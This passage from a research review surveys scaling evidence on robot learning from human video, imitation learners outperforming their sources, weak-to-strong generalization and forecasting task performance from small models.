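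| Bi and colleagues | 2,000 to 20,000 hours | Human video | 18% |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 5,000 hours | Robots, tasks used in fine-tuning | 10% |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 5,000 hours | Robots, new tasks | 8% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 18 to 1,850 hours | Robots, wrist translation only | 5% to 11% |

The comparison is rough because the teams used different models and defined error differently. Still, someone who planned a robot's training from the first two rows would probably expect too much. The fits are also looser on robots. Ma and colleagues fitted the same type of formula as EgoScale and got an r² of 0.86 for tasks in the fine-tuning data and 0.94 for new ones. The first 100 hours of video produced more than half of their improvement over a model without this pre-training.

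### Coarse and fine movements

Yuan and colleagues found that more human video improved only part of the movement. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that hand-tracking software's mistakes are large enough to hide small finger movements but not large wrist movements.

Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, give some support for this. They used 532 cooking videos filmed from several angles, so they could locate the hands much more accurately than with a single camera. A robot trained on a few demonstrations plus these videos succeeded in about 42% of trials across six tasks. The success rate was about 25% when the hand positions in the same videos were estimated from a single camera, and 12% without any video. The accuracy of the hand positions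 therefore seems to matter a great deal, though the confidence intervals are wide.

Fine movements may also need far more data in principle. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots on tasks such as pushing a peg into a hole, and varied how much room for error the task allowed. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

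where P is the tolerance in millimetres, c is a limit that no amount of data can overcome, and m and n are fitted constants. The cost rises very steeply near the limit. If a tolerance 4 mm above c takes 10 times some baseline number of demonstrations, then 2 mm above takes 100 times the baseline and 1 mm above takes 10,000 times.

For the peg, the limit c was a clearance of 2.35 mm. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm. If finger movements have a similar limit and hand-tracking accuracy determines it, another thousand hours of video with the same tracking accuracy would not help much.

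The demonstrator's habits also affected the limit. One demonstrator, a scripted program, realigned the peg twice before inserting it and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 mm. Another pushed the peg straight in and succeeded about half the time. When Xu and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations, the direct demonstrator produced the better learner, with a limit of 1.27 mm. Pausing to realign is a sensible heuristic for the demonstrator, but it means that nearly identical images require different movements depending on whether the realignment has already happened, which the learner can't always detect. A heuristic can therefore work well for the demonstrator and still transfer badly. These demonstrators were programs, so it is unclear whether careful human demonstrators would cause the same problem.

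### Why one study found a threshold and the others a slope

Kareer and colleagues kept the human video constant and varied the robot pre-training, whereas EgoScale and EgoStudy did the reverse. Transfer could therefore require a minimum level of robot pre-training and still improve steadily with more human video.

The measures also differ. Prediction error is continuous and averages over thousands of movements, while Kareer and colleagues relied on task scores from a few dozen trials. On the spice task, a trial counted as a failure unless all three bottles reached the rack. All-or-nothing scoring like this can make gradual improvement look sudden. Human video may already have been improving the robot's predictions at 25% without changing its score.

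Measurement probably isn't the whole explanation, because the training recipe also matters. Kareer and colleagues treated the person as another robot and let the model learn how the two correspond. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach with only 150 robot demonstrations per task. Human video raised success only from 12% to 17.5% when the same parts of the network read and produced both human and robot movements, but to about 42% when each had its own parts. A better design can therefore produce transfer from human video with little robot data, which suggests that the threshold, like the one for FLAN, is specific to a training recipe.

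A small amount of matched data can also align human and robot data. Zheng and colleagues recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in the same setting, and trained a model on these recordings after the large-scale human video. The robot could then fold a shirt with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models failed if their training left out either the large-scale video or the matched recordings.

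With enough human video, even varied robot pre-training seems unnecessary. In their scaling experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a robot on human video and then directly on a few demonstrations of each task, and it still improved as the amount of video increased. They used at least 1,000 hours of video, compared with 14 hours across all four tasks in the study by Kareer and colleagues.

EgoStudy also casts doubt on the idea that transfer requires matching representations of human and robot hands. With more human video, these representations became more alike in the vision-language-action model but not consistently in the world-action model. Yet the world-action model's wrist error on the real robot fell almost as much as the vision-language-action model's.

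More robot data can reduce the benefit of human video. Li and colleagues collected 50 robot demonstrations per task in each of 3, 5 or 10 settings, then tested the robot in new settings.

| Settings with robot demonstrations | Robot data only | With human video | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% | 29.7 |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% | 21.1 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 12.5 |

This looks like the opposite of what Kareer and colleagues found, but the robot data played different roles in the two studies. Here, the robot data showed the target task itself, so each extra setting left less for the human video to add. In the other study, the extra robot data came from pre-training on many other tasks and helped the model use the video. A formula for transfer from people would need separate terms for the two kinds of robot data, possibly with opposite signs.

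### Variety or amount

Most of these experiments increased variety and amount together, since more hours usually include more places and objects. Ma and colleagues made the best attempt to separate them. They pre-trained two versions of the same model, one on human video and the other on an equal amount of robot data, up to 5,000 hours each, then fine-tuned both on 1,500 robot demonstrations. On new tasks, the version pre-trained on human video kept improving as the hours increased, while the version pre-trained on robot data stopped improving.

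They attribute this to variety. In two-hour samples, the human video covered more scenes and more combinations of action and object than the robot data. But people also moved more smoothly and spent less time idle, so an hour of human video contained more movement to learn from.

The size of the advantage is also unclear. The abstract gives a 24% lower error for equal amounts of data, which reads like a comparison with robot pre-training. In the results section, however, the 24% is relative to a model with neither kind of pre-training, so the advantage over the robot-trained version is presumably smaller. A follow-up, *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), measured success rates on a set of robot tasks called RoboTwin. Human video gave higher rates than robot data at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours, but the paper claims no advantage at 100 hours.

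Other comparisons had similar results. Li and colleagues' robot averaged about 42% success with 28 hours of everyday cooking recordings, and about 19% with 145 hours of laboratory recordings from the EgoDex dataset. According to Zheng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues had earlier found that a robot's success in new settings followed an approximate power law in the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping.

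EgoStudy is hard to interpret, though it seems to offer the most dramatic evidence. Wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times higher after pre-training on EgoDex than after pre-training on a similar amount of video from several sources. Yuan and colleagues first say that both versions also trained on robot data, but then attribute part of the gap to a difference in robot data. If the EgoDex version had no robot data, that alone could explain most of the gap.

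The kind of variety also matters. Bi and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, which was pre-trained on many robots and tasks, on five tasks for a robot with human-like hands. π0.5 failed all 20 trials of every task. A model pre-trained on human video succeeded in 51% of trials after the same fine-tuning. Bi and colleagues developed the second model themselves, and they gave no credit for partial success, but the result suggests that varied experience with other robots doesn't necessarily teach a model to use fingers.

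### Larger models

EgoStudy has the most direct comparison of model sizes. Yuan and colleagues replaced the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in their vision-language-action model with an 8-billion-parameter version. Adding human video reduced the wrist error by about the same amount with either version, so doubling the size of this component didn't increase transfer from people.

For the world-action model, however, extra human video no longer reliably reduced the error when the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 replaced the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. Yuan and colleagues conclude that world-action models depend more on a capable video generator. Size could be the reason, but the two generators come from different releases and differ in more than size. Ma and colleagues' model, also built on Wan2.2, did improve with more human video, so the training recipe may be part of the problem.

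Xu and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in a much smaller network. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot had to roll a ball into a target area. With their standard network, success stayed low and barely depended on the number of demonstrations, and the scaling law fitted with an r² of only 0.22. When they made the part of the network that generates movements four times as wide, success followed the scaling law for data closely, with an r² of 0.99. But they tried only two widths, and the demonstrations came from another trained program rather than a person.

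These comparisons would all make sense if a model needs a certain capacity before more demonstrations help, and gains little from extra parameters after that. Reading (a), that transfer grows with model size, would then hold only up to a size that depends on the task and the type of model. Each comparison covers only two sizes, which is too few to locate that limit. Kareer and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both suggest that larger models could benefit more from human video, but neither team varied model size.

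## Whether learners outperform the people they learn from

Researchers have found two main ways for a model to outperform the people it learns from. It can average out the mistakes of many people, or it can learn from a weak teacher while drawing on knowledge it already has. A robot that only copied its demonstrations could at best match the person who gave them, and a larger model would only bring it closer to that person's skill.

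### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three advisers each answer a question with two options, and the majority decides. If each is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right in larger groups.

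| Advisers | Each right 60%, independent mistakes | Each right 40%, independent mistakes | Each right 60%, all make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

Voting does nothing about mistakes that everyone shares, which is a problem for common human biases such as anchoring.

A model trained on many people's choices can produce the result of a similar vote without anyone organising one. Suppose 40% of players in some chess position choose a good move, while 30% choose one blunder and 30% choose another. A well-trained imitator gives the three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it picks moves in those proportions, it blunders as often as the players did. But developers can exaggerate the differences between the probabilities by lowering a setting called temperature. The usual method raises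 each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. The good move's probability is then 47% at a temperature of 0.5, 90% at 0.1 and almost 100% at 0.001.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can outperform the chess players it learns from, using games from the site Lichess. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They call it "transcendence" when a model performs better than the best of its sources. They proved that if every source is equally likely to have supplied each example, a perfect imitator can't outperform the best source when sampled at a temperature of 1, because its expected performance is the average of theirs.

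At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally scores around 95%. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a weak player might lose with one bad move. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of choosing the move ranked best by the engine Stockfish from 22.6% to 29.6%.

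The third model's rating did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions were less varied in the datasets with higher rating limits, which fits this explanation. But all three models had 50 million parameters, so 1500 might also be close to the best a network of that size can do when it plays from text alone.

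Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

### Choosing and combining sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to sources who share mistakes or know different things. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of these facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. This let them compare each model's answers with exactly what its sources knew.

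| How the model outperforms its sources | What the training data must contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | Many experts with independent mistakes | Over 80% correct from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Selecting the right expert | Experts who write mostly about what they know | Nearly 100% correct from enough experts who each knew 1% or 10% |
| Combining knowledge | Many examples of facts being combined | 34% correct on questions that no expert could answer |

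The first result was possible because the questions had many possible answers. About 20 of the 100 experts agreed on the right one, while the other 80 scattered across many wrong ones. In a vote between only two options, advisers who are usually wrong make the outcome worse.

Selection can correct mistakes that most people share. If most people believe a legal myth but lawyers write far more about law than anyone else, the correct answer can still be the most common one in the training text. Selection fails if people who are wrong about a subject write more about it than people who are right.

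The third way is closest to transferring knowledge to a new domain. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, so neither could say where the book's author was born. The 34% accuracy came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and simple shortcuts would have scored 20%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised its accuracy above 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer. Preliminary tests suggested that, without this written step, larger models did only slightly better. Abreu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the gap between knowing single facts and combining them does not shrink as models grow.

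### A weak teacher and a stronger student

Another way past the ceiling relies on what the student knows before the teacher's lessons begin. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
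2. Fine-tune a larger pre-trained model on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. A larger student can score higher yet recover a smaller share of the gap. If it scores 75% with the same supervisor and its ceiling is 90%, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half.

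The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The larger students had also received far more pre-training computation, which varied by a factor of about ten million across the models.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Fell |
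| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stayed low |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. As students got larger, they closed a larger share of the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could achieve with correct labels on language tasks, but a smaller share on chess puzzles. The decline in chess isn't just a result of the gap growing, because the students' accuracy also levelled off and may have begun to fall.

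Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only needs to bring out what a strong student already knows, not teach it new abilities. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes on language tasks, whereas they would be expected to copy more if size simply made a model a better imitator. The students still learned some of the mistakes, and often got worse when trained too long. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

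The effect of size depended on the training method. When the team rewarded students for confidence in their own answers, even where they disagreed with the supervisor, the largest student with the weakest supervisor recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks, up from about 25%. In chess, when the team trained a series of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. Neither method worked well on every task.

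### Later tests of weak supervision

In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that students recovered less of the gap when their supervisors were much weaker than they were, as in chess. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 12 pairs of language models and found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's. This suggests that a student can learn new things from its supervisor as well as use what it already knew. If so, Burns and colleagues' ceiling is only an estimate, and a student could in principle exceed it.

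Theorists have tried to work out when a student should outperform its teacher. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher must be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student must not train on the teacher's answers for too long. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines when a student's error can follow a better scaling law than its teacher's in simplified networks. If most of the teacher's error comes from the chance selection of its training examples, a suitable student can always achieve this, much as averaging cancels out independent mistakes.

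*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a size threshold, also for simplified networks. Under some conditions, the student outperforms its teacher only if it is wider than a certain value, and above that width, more of the teacher's answers help. Under other conditions, it outperforms the teacher only if the number of those answers is within a limited range. The smooth-law view and the threshold view therefore both have some theoretical support here, but neither result shows which conditions apply to a large language model.

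A more recent experiment shows how much depends on the training method, even when the sizes of supervisor and student stay the same. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and recovered 97%. However, the improvement may be specific to the test. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, it disappeared when Anthropic tried to transfer it to a production model.

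### Copying a rule-based program in NetHack

Averaging helps little when a learner copies one source that keeps making the same mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy AutoAscend, a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack using hand-written rules. AutoAscend averages about 17,000 points, compared with about 127,000 for human players, so even a perfect copy would be poor by human standards.

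They trained networks of 200,000 to 200 million parameters with various amounts of computation. For each amount, there was a best size. Smaller networks had too little capacity, while larger ones used up the computation before they had seen enough examples. As computation C increased, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training examples D grew roughly as

N ∝ C^α and D ∝ C^β

The best values depended on whether the aim was to predict AutoAscend's moves or to score well in the game:

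| Aim | α | β | With ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest prediction loss | 0.61 | 0.39 | 4.1 times the parameters, 2.5 times the examples |
| Highest game score | 0.51 | 0.49 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.1 times the examples |

A second fitting method gave almost the same exponents for loss, but an α of about 0.61 instead of 0.51 for game score. The recommended network size is therefore less certain for playing well than for predicting well.

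For 40 billion training examples, the formulas gave an optimal size of 138 million parameters for minimizing loss but only 32 million for maximizing score. Tuyls and colleagues trained networks of both sizes, and a third with 45 million parameters on 55 billion examples. The loss matched the forecast almost exactly, and the scores were slightly better than predicted. This is good evidence for forecasting with more data and computation, but weaker evidence for forecasting with larger models, because none of the three was larger than the largest network in the original experiments.

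The best network scored 7,784 points with one type of character, the human monk. That beat the 4,504 points that earlier networks trained only on recorded games had reached at most, but it was well below AutoAscend's average of 17,274. The fitted curve also levels off well below AutoAscend's score. One possible reason is that AutoAscend tracks events and uses information that the network can't see. Giving a network a longer record of the game and a list of the items it was carrying made its predictions more accurate.

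In eight Atari games, where the demonstrators were other neural networks, the learners' scores levelled off at exactly the demonstrator's average score. A better demonstrator raised this limit, but larger networks did not exceed it. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a learner can outperform a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random. AutoAscend's mistakes probably aren't random, because its rules will tend to produce the same mistake in similar situations.

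### Chess without search

The best evidence on the effect of size when the teacher is very strong comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained transformers to predict these estimates without searching, then had them play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. A network that predicts the estimates well replaces a long calculation with a quick judgement, much as a human heuristic does.

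| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

Play improved by about 60 rating points per doubling in size between the first two networks and by about 40 per doubling between the last two. The ratings have margins of error of 15 to 18 points, so the apparent slowdown could be due to chance. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would eventually close the remaining gap of about 400 points or whether a different design is needed.

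Larger networks also needed enough data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to memorise the training positions, but this did not happen with 100,000 games. In a smaller experiment, a 9-million-parameter network solved 83% of puzzles when it learned the value of every move, compared with 66% when it learned only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of this difference seems to arise because the first method provides many more examples.

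The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, though this rating is on a different scale from the tournament ratings. The network therefore plays better than nearly all the people whose games supplied the positions, but it learned to judge those positions from a stronger engine. A system trained by self-play, such as AlphaZero, has no teacher to copy, so it isn't limited by a teacher's strength.

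### Advantages that many tasks lack

Chess and NetHack have scores, so researchers can tell when a learner outperforms its source. The language benchmarks have answer keys, which Burns and colleagues needed to calculate how much of the performance gap the students recovered. Someone who trains a model to give management advice has no answer key, and may not notice if the model only learns to sound like its advisers. Of Burns and colleagues' three tasks, predicting which answers people prefer is the closest to this kind of judgement, and students recovered the least of the gap on that task.

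Averaging also needs many people to face the same choice and to answer in a form that can be counted. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, and Lichess supplied about a billion games. Few situations in business recur exactly, and two managers with the same plan would describe it in different words. Robots that learn from human video may have only a few hours of it for each task.

A human teacher may also be harder to outperform than a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that large models learn much about human behaviour in pre-training, so they may find human mistakes easier to copy than a weaker model's. Pre-training data also includes plenty of human-level work, which makes that level easier to bring out than anything beyond it. Their finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes might therefore not hold with human teachers.

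## Whether small models can forecast the transfer of large ones

Before paying to train a large model, developers want to know what it will gain from earlier training. They can often forecast loss well, as the work on loss-to-loss laws showed, but users care about task scores. Transfer is harder to forecast than a single score because it is the difference between two scores, and the forecaster has to predict both.

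### The two-step forecast

The usual method starts with a set of small models. The forecaster fits one formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the amount of data D, and another that converts the loss L into a task score, usually with an S-shaped curve:

L = E + A × N^(−a) + B × D^(−b)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, L₀ is the loss at which a model solves half the problems, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

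A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. In this invented example, L₀ is 2.00, k is 40, and every forecast of the loss is 1% too high.

| True loss | Forecast loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 2.121 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 2.05 | 2.071 | 11.9% | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| 2.00 | 2.020 | 50.0% | 31.0% | 19.0 |
| 1.95 | 1.970 | 88.1% | 77.2% | 10.9 |
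| 1.90 | 1.919 | 98.2% | 96.2% | 2.0 |

The error is largest in the middle of the curve, where it is steepest. If the true loss is 2.00, a loss forecast that is off by 0.2% would miss the score by about 4 points.

Small errors in forecasting loss can cause larger errors in forecasting transfer. Suppose a pre-trained model has a loss of 2.00 and a model trained from scratch has a loss of 2.05. Transfer is then about 38 points. If the forecast loss is 1% too high for the pre-trained model and 1% too low for the model trained from scratch, predicted transfer is less than 8 points. If both forecasts are 1% too high, the errors partly cancel and predicted transfer is about 25 points.

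Real models show a similar contrast between loss and scores. Delphi is a set of openly available language models trained with the same recipe at different scales. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, and used 300 times less computation than training that model. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the two-step method to forecast the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they fitted both steps to smaller models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the smaller models solved almost nothing and their scores showed no trend to extend.

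They then fitted the score curve to eleven stronger models from outside the Delphi set. The curve fitted well, but forecasts from much smaller Delphi models were still poor. The target was on a steep part of the curve, so small errors in its predicted loss produced large errors in its predicted score. A developer training the most capable model of its time couldn't use this method, because there would be no stronger models to fit the curve to.

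### Hints and direct forecasts

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the test easier until small models can score on it. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and vary the hint level H from 0 (no hint) to 1 (everything except the final answer). Without its terms for a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁ × S + b₂ × H + b₃)))

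where S is the base-10 logarithm of training computation or parameter count. If b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 8, for example, seeing a quarter of the solution raises the score as much as ten times the computation. Small models with hints can then reveal the curve that large models will follow without them. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, this reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and it depends on small models being able to use a hint. Delphi models with less than a tenth of the largest model's computation scored at most 12% on GSM8K, even when given the full solution up to the answer. Only one of the five model families in the study was built to measure the effect of scale.

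Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and predict scores directly from training computation C:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

One study trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times more computation than any in the fit. For multiple-choice tests, it first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. The direct formula was off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

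Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound between the steps, and report that the two-step formulas often fitted the smaller runs better. Their published averages show the opposite, with an r² of 0.99 for the direct formula and 0.94 and 0.97 for the two-step ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from the two-step formulas' poorer fit.

Developers can sometimes forecast task scores from model size. A formula with separate terms for parameters and data predicted the scores of held-out runs with an average error of 1.8 points. But the team left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing when fitting the direct formula, and models trained only on a collection of web text stayed near chance in code and mathematics.

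### Why only 39% of tasks fitted

Lourie and colleagues asked how often task scores follow a simple trend at all. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of various sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. The formula in question was

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

If it holds, a plot of the score against e^(c × loss) is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger models. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks into six patterns:

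| Pattern | Scores as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Close to a straight line after the transformation |
| Inverse | Get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Change direction |
| Noisy | Improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Show no clear trend |
| Breakthrough | Stay low, then rise along an S-shaped curve |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might arrive at a somewhat different share. Some of the other 61% could still be forecast. A breakthrough task might follow an S-shaped curve closely, and a forecaster could use that curve if they had results from both sides of the rise, but small models often supply results from only one side.

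Gadre and colleagues had reported that error averaged over tasks follows a regular trend. Both findings can be right, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average. But an average over 46 tasks can't be used to predict whether training on mathematics will help with planning.

Small changes in set-up also altered the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who used some of the same training text and ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Gadre and colleagues' scores changed direction as loss fell, while Magnusson and colleagues' scores followed a clean trend. The teams used different network designs and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson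 and colleagues' results had no visible trend, but only because their models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion about which models do better. At equal loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better on questions about conversations than models trained on the C4 dataset, but at equal loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. This matters for studies of transfer, which often compare models trained on different sources.

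Lourie and colleagues conclude that each team has to check for a trend in its own setting. Their evidence comes from only two earlier projects, and they acknowledge that better methods could make forecasts more reliable.

### Equal loss and equal ability

One reply is that loss does track ability if the pre-training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with equal loss on the same pre-training data have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this on several tasks with two network designs, all the models followed the same trend. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of 14 to 600 million parameters also fell on a single curve for each task, whether the training repeated the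 same text or used paraphrases of it.

This helps a developer choose between two designs, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute. But it doesn't show in advance which abilities those will be, and it is of limited use for transfer, because a pre-trained model and its baseline always have different training data. Each may have its own curve from loss to score, and the forecaster needs both curves.

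*Small-Scale Experiments* also gives one reason forecasts from small models go wrong. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Some irregular results in the literature may therefore come from poor tuning.

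Long extrapolations can be unreliable even with good tuning. When the team fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each fit gave a different estimate of the floor. In a comparison of two network designs, the predicted winner at very large scale depended on whether the team assumed both had the same floor. The transfer gap of Mikami and Barnett is also a floor, so estimates of it from small models deserve similar caution.

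### A learned predictor

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) accepted in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no single formula fits every task, and trained a small neural network to forecast task scores. They used 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network took as input a model's task scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the model gave to individual words, and predicted the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas fitted to each task.

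Each method had a different advantage in this comparison. The formulas received the true later loss, which a forecaster would not have, and the network received early scores from the run it was predicting. Those early scores seem to matter most, because a version of the network with no information about loss or word probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement.

The network is useful for deciding which runs to continue. Given the start of two runs, it correctly predicted which would have the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formulas. It also gives uncertainty ranges, and those meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

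But the predictor forecasts the later part of a run from the earlier part, as Cheng and colleagues did for reinforcement learning, so a developer must already have started training the large model. It worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters after learning only from smaller ones, which suggests that training curves have similar shapes across sizes.

### Forecasts from public models

Researchers can also fit curves to models that other people have trained, which is called observational scaling. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models and six tests to estimate the best score a developer can realistically expect from a given amount of pre-training computation. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall below. They then checked whether these boundaries still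 held for models released in the following months.

On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of 98%. A boundary that was much too high would also pass this check, because the share can't exceed 100%. A second measure, which penalises boundaries that are too high, was also stable on those tests. On competition mathematics, the boundary kept rising, and newer models exceeded it more often than they should have.

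Across all six tests, the share below the boundary missed its target by an average of 2.2 points. A boundary that ignored computation missed by 3.6, so knowing the computation helped only moderately on this measure. Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only within the range of computation used to fit it, so their results concern newer models rather than larger ones.

The best scores after fine-tuning rose more consistently with computation than the base models' scores did. This supports using computation to estimate a model's potential, but not to forecast the score of a particular model, which may fall well below the best score reached with the same amount of computation.

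### Baselines and units

Forecasting transfer raises problems that forecasting scores does not. One is that researchers must tune the from-scratch baseline as carefully as the pre-trained model. Suppose transfer truly lowers the loss by 0.20 in both a small model and a large one, but poor settings raise the small baseline's loss by 0.10 and the large baseline's by 0.02. Measured transfer would then be 0.30 for the small model and 0.22 for the large one. It would seem to shrink with size only because the small model was harder to tune.

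The unit matters as much. The invented scores below give three different trends.

| Model | From scratch | Pre-trained | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 50% | 10 | 25% | 17% |
| Medium | 60% | 70% | 10 | 17% | 25% |
| Large | 80% | 90% | 10 | 12.5% | 50% |

Transfer is constant when measured in points, but it halves when measured as a relative gain and triples when measured as a share of errors removed. Each unit is valid, but different users may prefer different ones. A user who checks every answer by hand may care most about the errors removed, while someone paying per correct answer may prefer points. Effective data transferred, the measure used by Hernandez and colleagues, can give another trend, as it did for heart recordings.

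Separating the initial gap from how it changes with scale also helps. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) does this for different kinds of text, including regional varieties of English, by fitting a law to relative performance. Pre-training could similarly give a model a large initial advantage that shrinks with scale, and a single average would hide the change.

### Contamination and practice

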